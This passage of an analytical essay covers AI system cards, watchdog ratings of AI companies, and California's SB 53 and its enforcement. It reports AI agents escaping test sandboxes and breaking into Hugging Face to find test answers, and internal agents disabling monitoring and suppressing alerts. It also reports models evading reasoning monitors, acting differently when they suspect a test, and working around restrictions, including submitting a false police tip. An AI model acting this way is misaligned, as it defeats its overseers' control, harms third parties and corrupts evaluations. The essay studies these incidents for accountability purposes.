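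Anthropic kept working on the problem, and its *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 has a separate section on such tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in frontier models: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabeling, and coaching whistleblowers. One of the researchers works at the UK's AI Security Institute, but two work at Anthropic, so this is not an independent check.

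### Eight articles about a launch

By contrast, in a sample of eight pieces on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched on November 9, 2026, no headline mentioned a safety finding. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, led with benchmark records and a 20 percent price cut. Digital Matters' *Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) promised to explain who could use which version and at what price. Ubergizmo's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.2 And Mythos 5.2 To Accelerate Tech Tasks* (2026) emphasized faster technical work. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* mentioned an operating system the model built from scratch. The Turkish summary in Webrazzi's *Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 ve Mythos 5.2'yi tanıttı* (2026) covered speed and access.

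The comparison covers only the headlines and opening summaries of those five pieces, so any of them may cite the system card further down. It covers the body of the other three, one of which quotes the card, while two rely on what Anthropic announced.

Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) carries a TechCrunch report that quotes Anthropic acknowledging that Mythos 5.2 has "stronger covert capabilities" than earlier Claude models on several tests, especially when a monitor can't see its reasoning. In the same passage, Anthropic argues that the model's performance is still low in absolute terms. TechCrunch also reported Anthropic's admission in the announcement that the new models voice suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models.

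*Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) links only to the announcement. It repeats the favorable safety findings that the models were less likely to mislead users and that Mythos 5.2 tried to escape a deliberately weakened test environment in about 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) describes abilities, guardrails and price but doesn't mention the card.

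Eight pieces about one launch, mostly from technology websites, are too few to estimate how often journalists use system cards. The sample includes no national newspaper or broadcaster, and later articles may have been more thorough. But these pieces show how the announcement can shape first-day stories. Anthropic put performance, coding, cybersecurity and science ahead of safety on its page, and most of the headlines followed a similar order.

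Specialist readers took longer and found more. Two days after the launch, Mowshowitz disputed Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research, a decision that neither Gangwar's article nor the Slashdot item mentions. A day later, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examined the model's suspicion of being tested, which TechCrunch had reported. According to the card, this suspicion appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43 percent of the transcripts from one set of tests, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. But cheema found almost nothing in the card on whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. If models behave better when they suspect a test, the 3.1 percent that Gangwar reported may make the model look better behaved than it is.

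Journalists also need to check who controlled the text they quote. The card includes a summary of METR's evaluation, in which METR (2026) judges the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final version.

### What researchers do with the cards

Researchers have time to read many cards and compare them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index and the review based on the STREAM checklist both used developers' documents as data on industry practice, and the gaps they found became a list of what a standard should require. Critics of the blackmail research are similarly working out standards for experiments. According to Transformer, researchers at the UK institute now write down hypotheses about a model's abilities and tendencies before they design the tests.

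Independent tests can also contradict a card even if the testers didn't set out to check it. NeuronFeed reports that the evaluation company Andon Labs had Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 run simulated businesses. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. In its June card, Anthropic had called the two models' behavior roughly comparable.

The gap in price fixing is only a weak reason to doubt Anthropic's comparison, because chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten if the two models were equally likely to fix prices. Andon Labs also tested business conduct, while Anthropic's comparison summarized many kinds of behavior. Nothing suggests that the card prompted the test.

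### Who gets the attention

Defenders of disclosure can point out that a few reporters brought a finding from one page of a long, technical card to a wide audience, and that it came up in Congress. Hardly any of those people would have opened the card. The coverage also led Sacks and others to scrutinize the test, and they exposed weaknesses that a reader of the card might have missed.

Critics can reply that journalists chose the most vivid result and that Anthropic decided which results they could choose from. A competitor that had never run such a test had no blackmail rate to put in a headline, so the more open company could look like the more dangerous one. The June study reduced this unfairness by testing competitors' models too, but Anthropic again decided what to test. When one company's card contains an alarming figure, reporters can ask its competitors whether they have run the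 same test and what they found, without waiting for another such study.

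## Watchdog groups that read disclosures on others' behalf

Reporters on deadline rarely have time to compare a new system card with what the developer promised a year earlier. A few nonprofits and bloggers make these comparisons and publish the results as grades, complaints and summaries. They are intermediaries, like the community groups that used mortgage data against banks.

### How one reader can serve many

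Most shareholders rely on others to read company accounts. Financial analysts study annual reports closely and sell forecasts based on them. When their clients trade on those forecasts, the share price moves, so even an investor who has never heard of the analysts pays a price that reflects some of what they found.

Watchdog groups can save readers a lot of time. A careful reading of Anthropic's 319-page June card takes about 13 hours, so 1,000 people who each needed its contents would spend 13,000 hours reading it. If one specialist reads it and writes a summary that takes five minutes to read, the total reading time falls to about 100 hours, plus the time spent writing. But the 1,000 people then depend on one person's judgment of what matters.

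Financial analysts have two advantages over AI watchdogs. Investors pay for good analysis because it can make them money, whereas few people can profit from learning that a developer's danger threshold is vague. Investors also learn fairly soon whether a forecast was right, while a warning about a catastrophe may never be tested.

California's SB 53 makes watchdogs more important, because it requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks but provides no systematic way to check that they do. According to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

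### Grades for nine companies

The best-known rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which appeared in July. Seven experts volunteered to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, news reports and an optional survey of the companies. Scores follow the American school scale, on which an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0. The table shows the overall results and three of the six areas.

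| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |
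| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

Letter grades can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score was only 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs, since they combine technical risk assessment with governance and transparency.

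Critics complain that such ratings reward publishing more than safety. Ten of the 37 indicators are about information sharing, and each of the top three companies got its best grade in that area. The direct effect seems modest, however, since leaving information sharing out of a simple average of the six area grades lowers the top three companies' scores by only 0.12 to 0.15 points and doesn't change their order.

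The indirect effect is probably larger, because reviewers can only give credit for risk assessments they know about. A careful but secretive company could do badly in every area, although the survey lets it supply what it hasn't published. Rewarding openness is partly deliberate, since the institute also wants to make companies' practices visible and comparable. A buyer who wants to know which model is safest still needs other evidence.

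### What the safety frameworks promise

In December 2025, SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 companies' frontier safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

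They also calculated that a company matching the best competitor on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. This makes it harder for a company to argue that better commitments are impractical, since another company has already made each of them. The gap was widest for governance, where the combined best practices would score 75 percent and the median was 20 percent.

Many commitments were too vague for a watchdog to check whether companies had kept them. Companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. No company scored as high as 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept.

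The scores depend on SaferAI's idea of a good framework. The researchers based their criteria on a proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, was one of them. They partly answer this concern by publishing a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company or a critic can challenge any of them. They also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and that they assessed written commitments, which may not match what companies do. A company could therefore outscore a competitor that keeps its promises by making more ambitious ones, even if it breaks them.

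### Trackers and close readings

Some publications describe or criticize the documents without grading them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve policies, and *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* summarizes three, with a table. AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman's website, has rated companies' frameworks but also publishes more detailed criticism. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* goes through OpenAI's April 2025 revision point by point. It credits OpenAI with fixing a confused approach to misuse, but lists security commitments the revision lacks, such as reporting incidents and naming the attackers OpenAI plans to withstand.

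The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, runs a tracker called Watchtower that records changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases from the group's point of view. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

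Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The updated version scored 84.6 percent on one reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google first replied that those for Gemini 3 Pro applied, then later said it had run more. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on this newer model.

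The xAI case is easier to judge than Google's because xAI had published a number. Since 71.9 is more than 50, xAI could only argue about which models the rule covered. Outsiders couldn't judge whether Google's old evaluations still applied, because that depended on which model was running, and only Google knew that.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project's best-known complaint concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), dated February 5, was the first in which the company treated a model as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project compared the card with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which lists the ability that makes a model High, the risk this creates, and the safeguards OpenAI requires. The dispute is about these entries:

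| Part of the framework | Entry for High in cybersecurity |
|---|---|
| Ability | The model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks |
| Risk | Attacks increase. Also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that can bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine its efforts to manage every other risk |
| Safeguards | Among others, safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" |

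Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Safeguards against misalignment protect people from the model itself, for example if it deceives users or sabotages research.

OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged in the card that this would not be adequate for the formal report its framework describes. The main question was therefore whether the framework required these safeguards at all. In a note, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model with both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy, and it promised to clarify this in future versions.

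The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53, as Nolan (2026) reported on February 10 in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" and that the model had not shown long-range autonomy, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the new one. Fortune later changed its headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the claim.

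The framework's wording favors the Midas Project's reading. It mentions autonomy when describing one of the risks, but the entry on safeguards doesn't make autonomy a condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the rule, since a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to escape control. It also has some support in the framework, which discusses a misalignment report under the heading of long-range autonomy. But OpenAI published its explanation in the same document as the results, so readers couldn't object to the narrower rule before OpenAI relied on it.

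OpenAI's case that the model lacked long-range autonomy is weaker. OpenAI admits in the card that it has no robust tests for this. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but it did not apply the same caution to autonomy. The card also reports that a US government institute saw the model make new findings after "tens of hours of analysis". That doesn't prove the model could run an attack by itself, but it is a reason to want better evidence than indirect tests.

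### What California and OpenAI did next

In February, the California attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It has not publicly determined whether OpenAI broke the law with GPT-5.3-Codex.

In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework as its own policy. The new document has three risk tiers for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but in the section on mitigations OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures without linking each tier to particular safeguards. It may now be harder to catch OpenAI in a breach, because its more specific commitments are in a document that it no longer presents as its SB 53 framework.

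OpenAI had reasons for this change besides the complaint, though the timing might suggest a link. It also uses the new document to meet European rules. Anthropic had already made the same change just before SB 53 took effect, when it published a separate compliance framework and kept its more detailed safety policy voluntary.

The Midas Project soon used the new framework against OpenAI. In September, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the group alleged at least three more violations because OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again replied that it was confident in its compliance. It might argue that the framework requires tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", the kind of phrase that SaferAI had criticized.

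Some of the missing tiers matter little because a reader can work them out from the system card. The upper two tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons closely match the High and Critical levels in the Preparedness Framework. That framework has no equivalent for the loss-of-control tiers. Under the new framework, a model reaches the second of these tiers partly by being able to evade monitors that read its reasoning. Astra mostly evaded such a monitor in OpenAI's test when told to, so a reader would reasonably want to know whether OpenAI put it in that tier.

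OpenAI's largest changes came after an AI agent it was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had tightened its test environments, paused its largest planned training run of one kind, and begun work on another version of the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that in August the company also asked California to strengthen SB 53.

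Attorney General Rob Bonta also responded to the break-in, announcing a formal investigation in August and serving a subpoena in September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public and of knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

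The February complaint was also about safeguards for models in use inside OpenAI, so the Midas Project had identified a real weakness five months before the break-in. There is no clear evidence that its complaint led to the lawsuit, which LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) describes as a response to the hack.

### The case for concentrating on system cards

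Some people in online discussions of AI safety argue that system cards will get worse by default, and that outside groups should make scrutinizing them a priority. They expect developers to let AI models write more of each card before the models can do it well, to test earlier versions instead of the released one, and to rely more on secret information. They worry most that developers will have stronger reasons to mislead, because as models become more dangerous, an honest card is more likely to make a government step in, and a delay hurts a company more.

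Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety policy, wrote that its old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. According to Gallagher, Karnofsky does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

The evidence that cards are already getting worse is mixed. Anthropic's heavy redactions in METR's autumn review fit the prediction about secrecy, but OpenAI and Google now publish more detail about their tests than they did in spring 2025. People who expect the cards to get worse accept that AI could improve them by running more experiments, and that developers may put more work into a document that governments read closely.

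One proposal is for reviewers to check whether each conclusion follows from its premises, look for other explanations of the results, and ask each test's designers how they interpret the scores. Someone would also keep a ranked list of improvements for developers' staff. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, which comments on the disputed card section by section, is an example of this kind of review.

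This plan could backfire as news coverage of the blackmail test did, by making the more open company look worse. Supporters therefore suggest that anyone who criticizes a disclosed mistake should also name competitors that haven't said whether they made the same one, and demand that they answer. That seems sensible, and a watchdog could do it in one sentence.

### Small groups without legal powers

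Watchdogs have few people for the amount they review. The seven volunteers on the institute's panel had 333 combinations of company and indicator to consider, and a team of six produced SaferAI's 780 scores. Such groups also depend on donations or unpaid work. A donor who worries about AI catastrophes may prefer a group that finds alarming problems, so readers have reason to check a watchdog's quotations against the original documents. Detailed scores like SaferAI's make this easier than a letter grade does.

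The groups also belong to a small community. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, sits on the institute's panel, and Encode's general counsel backed the Midas Project's reading of OpenAI's framework. METR introduced the idea behind the safety policies that it now compares. Close contact with developers' staff helps a watchdog understand technical documents, but may make it reluctant to accuse people it knows. Several of the groups may also share the same assumptions, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups. This is a more likely problem than general leniency, which the record doesn't suggest.

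Watchdog groups' greatest weakness is that they can't make a company answer. Bonta could subpoena OpenAI, while the Midas Project could only compare published documents and ask questions. Gallagher acknowledges that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a release, and argues that the rules should come from outside the companies, as accounting standards do.

### Whether companies respond

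The best evidence that a rating changed a company's behavior concerns disclosure. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies took part in the institute's survey for the first time in its winter 2025 edition. In a smaller example, Google's second answer about Deep Think revealed evaluations that the company had not mentioned at first.

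It is harder to show that watchdogs have made any model safer. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessments, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the institute's index, but it may have had other reasons to improve. xAI later released a model that scored 49 percent on the MASK test, just within its limit. That score could reflect outside criticism, better training or chance.

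The companies with the best grades have also weakened their promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. Anthropic kept its C+ and its first place. Reputational pressure from grades evidently wasn't enough to hold the leading companies to their most demanding promises.

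Watchdogs could make their influence easier to measure by asking for a specific change. The September complaint does this, so anyone can check whether OpenAI's next system cards give a tier for loss of control. If OpenAI starts publishing the tier, it should say why, since a court case or a new law could also have prompted the change.

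## Checking whether a false or broken statement has consequences

The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking SB 53, but only the state can penalize the company for a violation. Before relying on a published statement, a reader should find out whether anyone could show it to be false and what would happen to the developer if they did.

### What SB 53 turns into a duty

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, which covers two groups of companies. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

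Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they approach ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, and risks from models used inside the company. The law does not specify where the thresholds should be or how strong the safeguards should be. Developers must review the framework every year, and if they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

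Each new frontier model also needs a transparency report by the time it is released. All frontier developers must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card with this information is enough. Release means making the model available for others to use, so a public preview like the one Google offered of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 would probably count. But access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model is exempt, and a company might try to claim that exemption for a preview.

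No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban applies to reasonable statements made in good faith.

Suppose a developer promises to test every model for a month, tests one for three weeks because of a scheduling error, and writes in its system card that it followed its framework. If the developer reasonably believed this, it has not broken the ban on misleading statements, but it has still failed to follow its framework, and the good-faith exception does not cover that failure.

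Only the attorney general can sue over these violations. The penalty depends on severity and is capped at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. The law firm summary *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) adds that SB 53 protects whistleblowers who report catastrophic dangers or violations. These whistleblowers may be the only people who know both what the company published and what it did.

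Frontier developers must report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027, the office will send the governor and legislature an annual report with anonymized, combined information.

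New York, Illinois and the European Union have related laws, which give officials different ways to learn that something is wrong.

| Jurisdiction | How officials can learn of a problem | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | Incident reports within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | Incident reports within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
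| Illinois | Annual independent audits | Signed in July 2026 |
| European Union | Incident reports, demands for documents, and the European Commission's own evaluations of models | Commission can fine developers since August 2026 |

The fines differ even more. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $10 billion in revenue would not change its plans over California's $1 million, but it might over Europe's 3 percent of turnover, which would be $300 million.

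### The attack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack. AI agents running on those models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets.

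OpenAI did not detect the attack. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it days later. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. The announcement was only partly voluntary, since Hugging Face already knew about the incident and could have made it public.

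SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The state said it fell below the law's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
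2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

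OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but nobody is known to have been hurt, which rules out the first and third kinds. The damage was far too small for the second. Only the fourth could apply, and it would require both that the agents deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk was materially higher. People could dispute whether either condition was met, and the developer is the first to decide.

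A later disclosure comes closer to the fourth kind. In early October, Boone reports, OpenAI revealed that agents used inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. Whether this met the definition depends on how the agents did it and how much danger their actions showed. The public would not necessarily know if OpenAI reported it to the Office of Emergency Services, because the reports are confidential.

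State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill, instead of vetoing it in 2024. The threshold in SB 53 seems badly placed for a law meant to warn officials early. A report of an attack in which hundreds of agents break into another company is useful because it can reach officials before anyone dies.

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and put its confidential information at risk. OpenAI had not supported SB 53 until after Newsom signed it.

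OpenAI's definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not an attack by agents on their own developer. The state alleges, however, that OpenAI's agents had also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. OpenAI proposed to address internal security separately, through stronger protections during development. Those protections might make such attacks rarer, but officials would not necessarily hear about the ones that still happened.

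The request also came late, in the final days of the California legislature's session. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor models in training if the amendments failed. Critics quoted in the article suspected OpenAI of seeking credit for restraint while advertising how good its unreleased models were at hacking. A definition this specific is useful to legislators even if the critics are right.

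### From a subpoena to a lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta could investigate OpenAI without SB 53's reporting rule. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report, notes that Bonta signed a binding agreement with OpenAI when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement requires security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Bonta also said he was watching whether the AI industry complied with state laws, such as those on consumer protection, data security and privacy.

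He announced the investigation in September, a month after the letter from 15 other attorneys general, and served a subpoena on September 30. The subpoena was meant to compel more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The Federal Trade Commission was reportedly also stepping up a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

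Bonta sued on November 16. The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter in the case because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state can use it against a company that has broken another statute.

The suit depends partly on OpenAI's public statements. The state argues that OpenAI assured people it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. The older Unfair Competition Law suits a deception claim better than SB 53, whose ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk and the developer's framework. OpenAI might argue that a general assurance about test environments concerns neither.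 The Unfair Competition Law also doesn't require the state to show that anyone's life was at risk.

According to Xinhua, the state claims that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures count the same kind of incident, OpenAI had disclosed at most a third of them. It may still have been investigating some of the rest, or considered them too minor to publish. Even so, this is good evidence that an official with legal powers can find out more than a reader of voluntary disclosures.

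Those powers have limits too. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. CalMatters reports that Bonta said the company had not provided details on dozens of incidents. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misaligned models, including publishing technical and independent reports, and said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

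The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted misleading messages individually, which could make the total far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices. An order to change how it tests models would probably matter more to OpenAI than a small fine.

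No court has yet decided whether OpenAI misled anyone. If the state wins, companies will have reason to believe that a published safety assurance can cost them money, even if SB 53 does not cover it.

### A false tip to the police

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions its models had taken on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The actions happened during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

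In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam and apparently did no harm. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic's report is a better example of voluntary disclosure than OpenAI's announcement. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken into its systems, but the police had no obvious way to tell that an AI model had written a piece of spam, and might never have found out without the report.

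SB 53 would not have made Anthropic tell them sooner. The tip does not seem to fit any of the four kinds of critical safety incident, and OpenAI's proposed definition would not cover it either, because filling in a public form does not bypass security controls. Even when an incident qualifies, the 15-day reporting period begins only when the developer discovers it. A company that monitors its models poorly can therefore take months to report an incident without missing the deadline. A law could address this by requiring developers to keep and regularly review records of what their agents do online.

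Because of the report, Anthropic's evaluations lost internet access and the police publicly rebuked the company. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies, and cited the false tip in their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The groups want a court order to stop what they consider unlawful development of frontier AI. Private parties can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge, which may be hard for advocacy groups to show.

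The groups base much of their case on the companies' warnings. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly" at roughly 25 percent. They also cite a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company that sells shares can be liable to investors if it omits a serious risk from such a filing, so it has a reason to publish the warning even though opponents may quote it.

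Voluntary incident reports lack that counterweight, so the police rebuke and the lawsuit could discourage further reports. But withholding reports is also risky, since Bonta cites incidents OpenAI didn't disclose when accusing it of a lack of transparency. A developer has less to gain by hiding an incident if it expects investigators to find it anyway.

The two companies' incidents differ too much to show which policy has worse consequences for a company. OpenAI's agents broke into another company and reached customer data, while Anthropic described the effects of its incidents as minimal. The harm alone could explain why California sued OpenAI.

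### The case that the law produces evidence

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a dilemma for policymakers. If they regulate too early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for better evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that can inform later laws. Its supporters do not claim that publication alone makes models safe.

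Because companies have much of the expertise, this approach trusts them to design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. Some of this is already happening. Watchdogs have used OpenAI's published framework to identify risk tiers missing from its system cards, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

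SB 53's provisions for checking are less convincing. The law gives the Office of Emergency Services incident reports and summaries but does not provide for routine inspections of developers. In the law's first year, the most important evidence about a loss of control came from Hugging Face, OpenAI's announcements and an investigation that could have taken place without SB 53. The law did not require a report on the event that it would have been most useful to learn about.

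Ziosi and coauthors accept that the law needs work. They want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. They also want it to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make capabilities grow extremely fast. They list several choices that are still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

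Several contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in these choices. One writer now works at Anthropic and another at the Office of Emergency Services, while an adviser to the project works at OpenAI. The report discloses these moves. They are a reason to look for independent support for any recommendation that would suit a developer or the office, though they do not make the report's arguments wrong.

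### When a specific promise is a liability

A large developer can violate SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework. Because the developer writes that framework, it has a reason to promise as little as possible.

Suppose one company promises to pause training if a model scores above 50 on a named test, and another promises to take "appropriate measures" if a model seems dangerous. If a model scores 51, the first company must pause training or break its promise. The second could add a safeguard, order more tests or hold a meeting, and call any of these appropriate. Both frameworks describe an approach to danger, as the law requires, but the company with the clearer promise takes the greater legal risk.

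The fine alone should not worry a large company much. A 10 percent chance of breaking a promise and paying the $1 million maximum amounts to an expected fine of $100,000. But a breach can also lead to an investigation, bad publicity or a private lawsuit, and lawyers may advise wording promises vaguely to reduce those risks.

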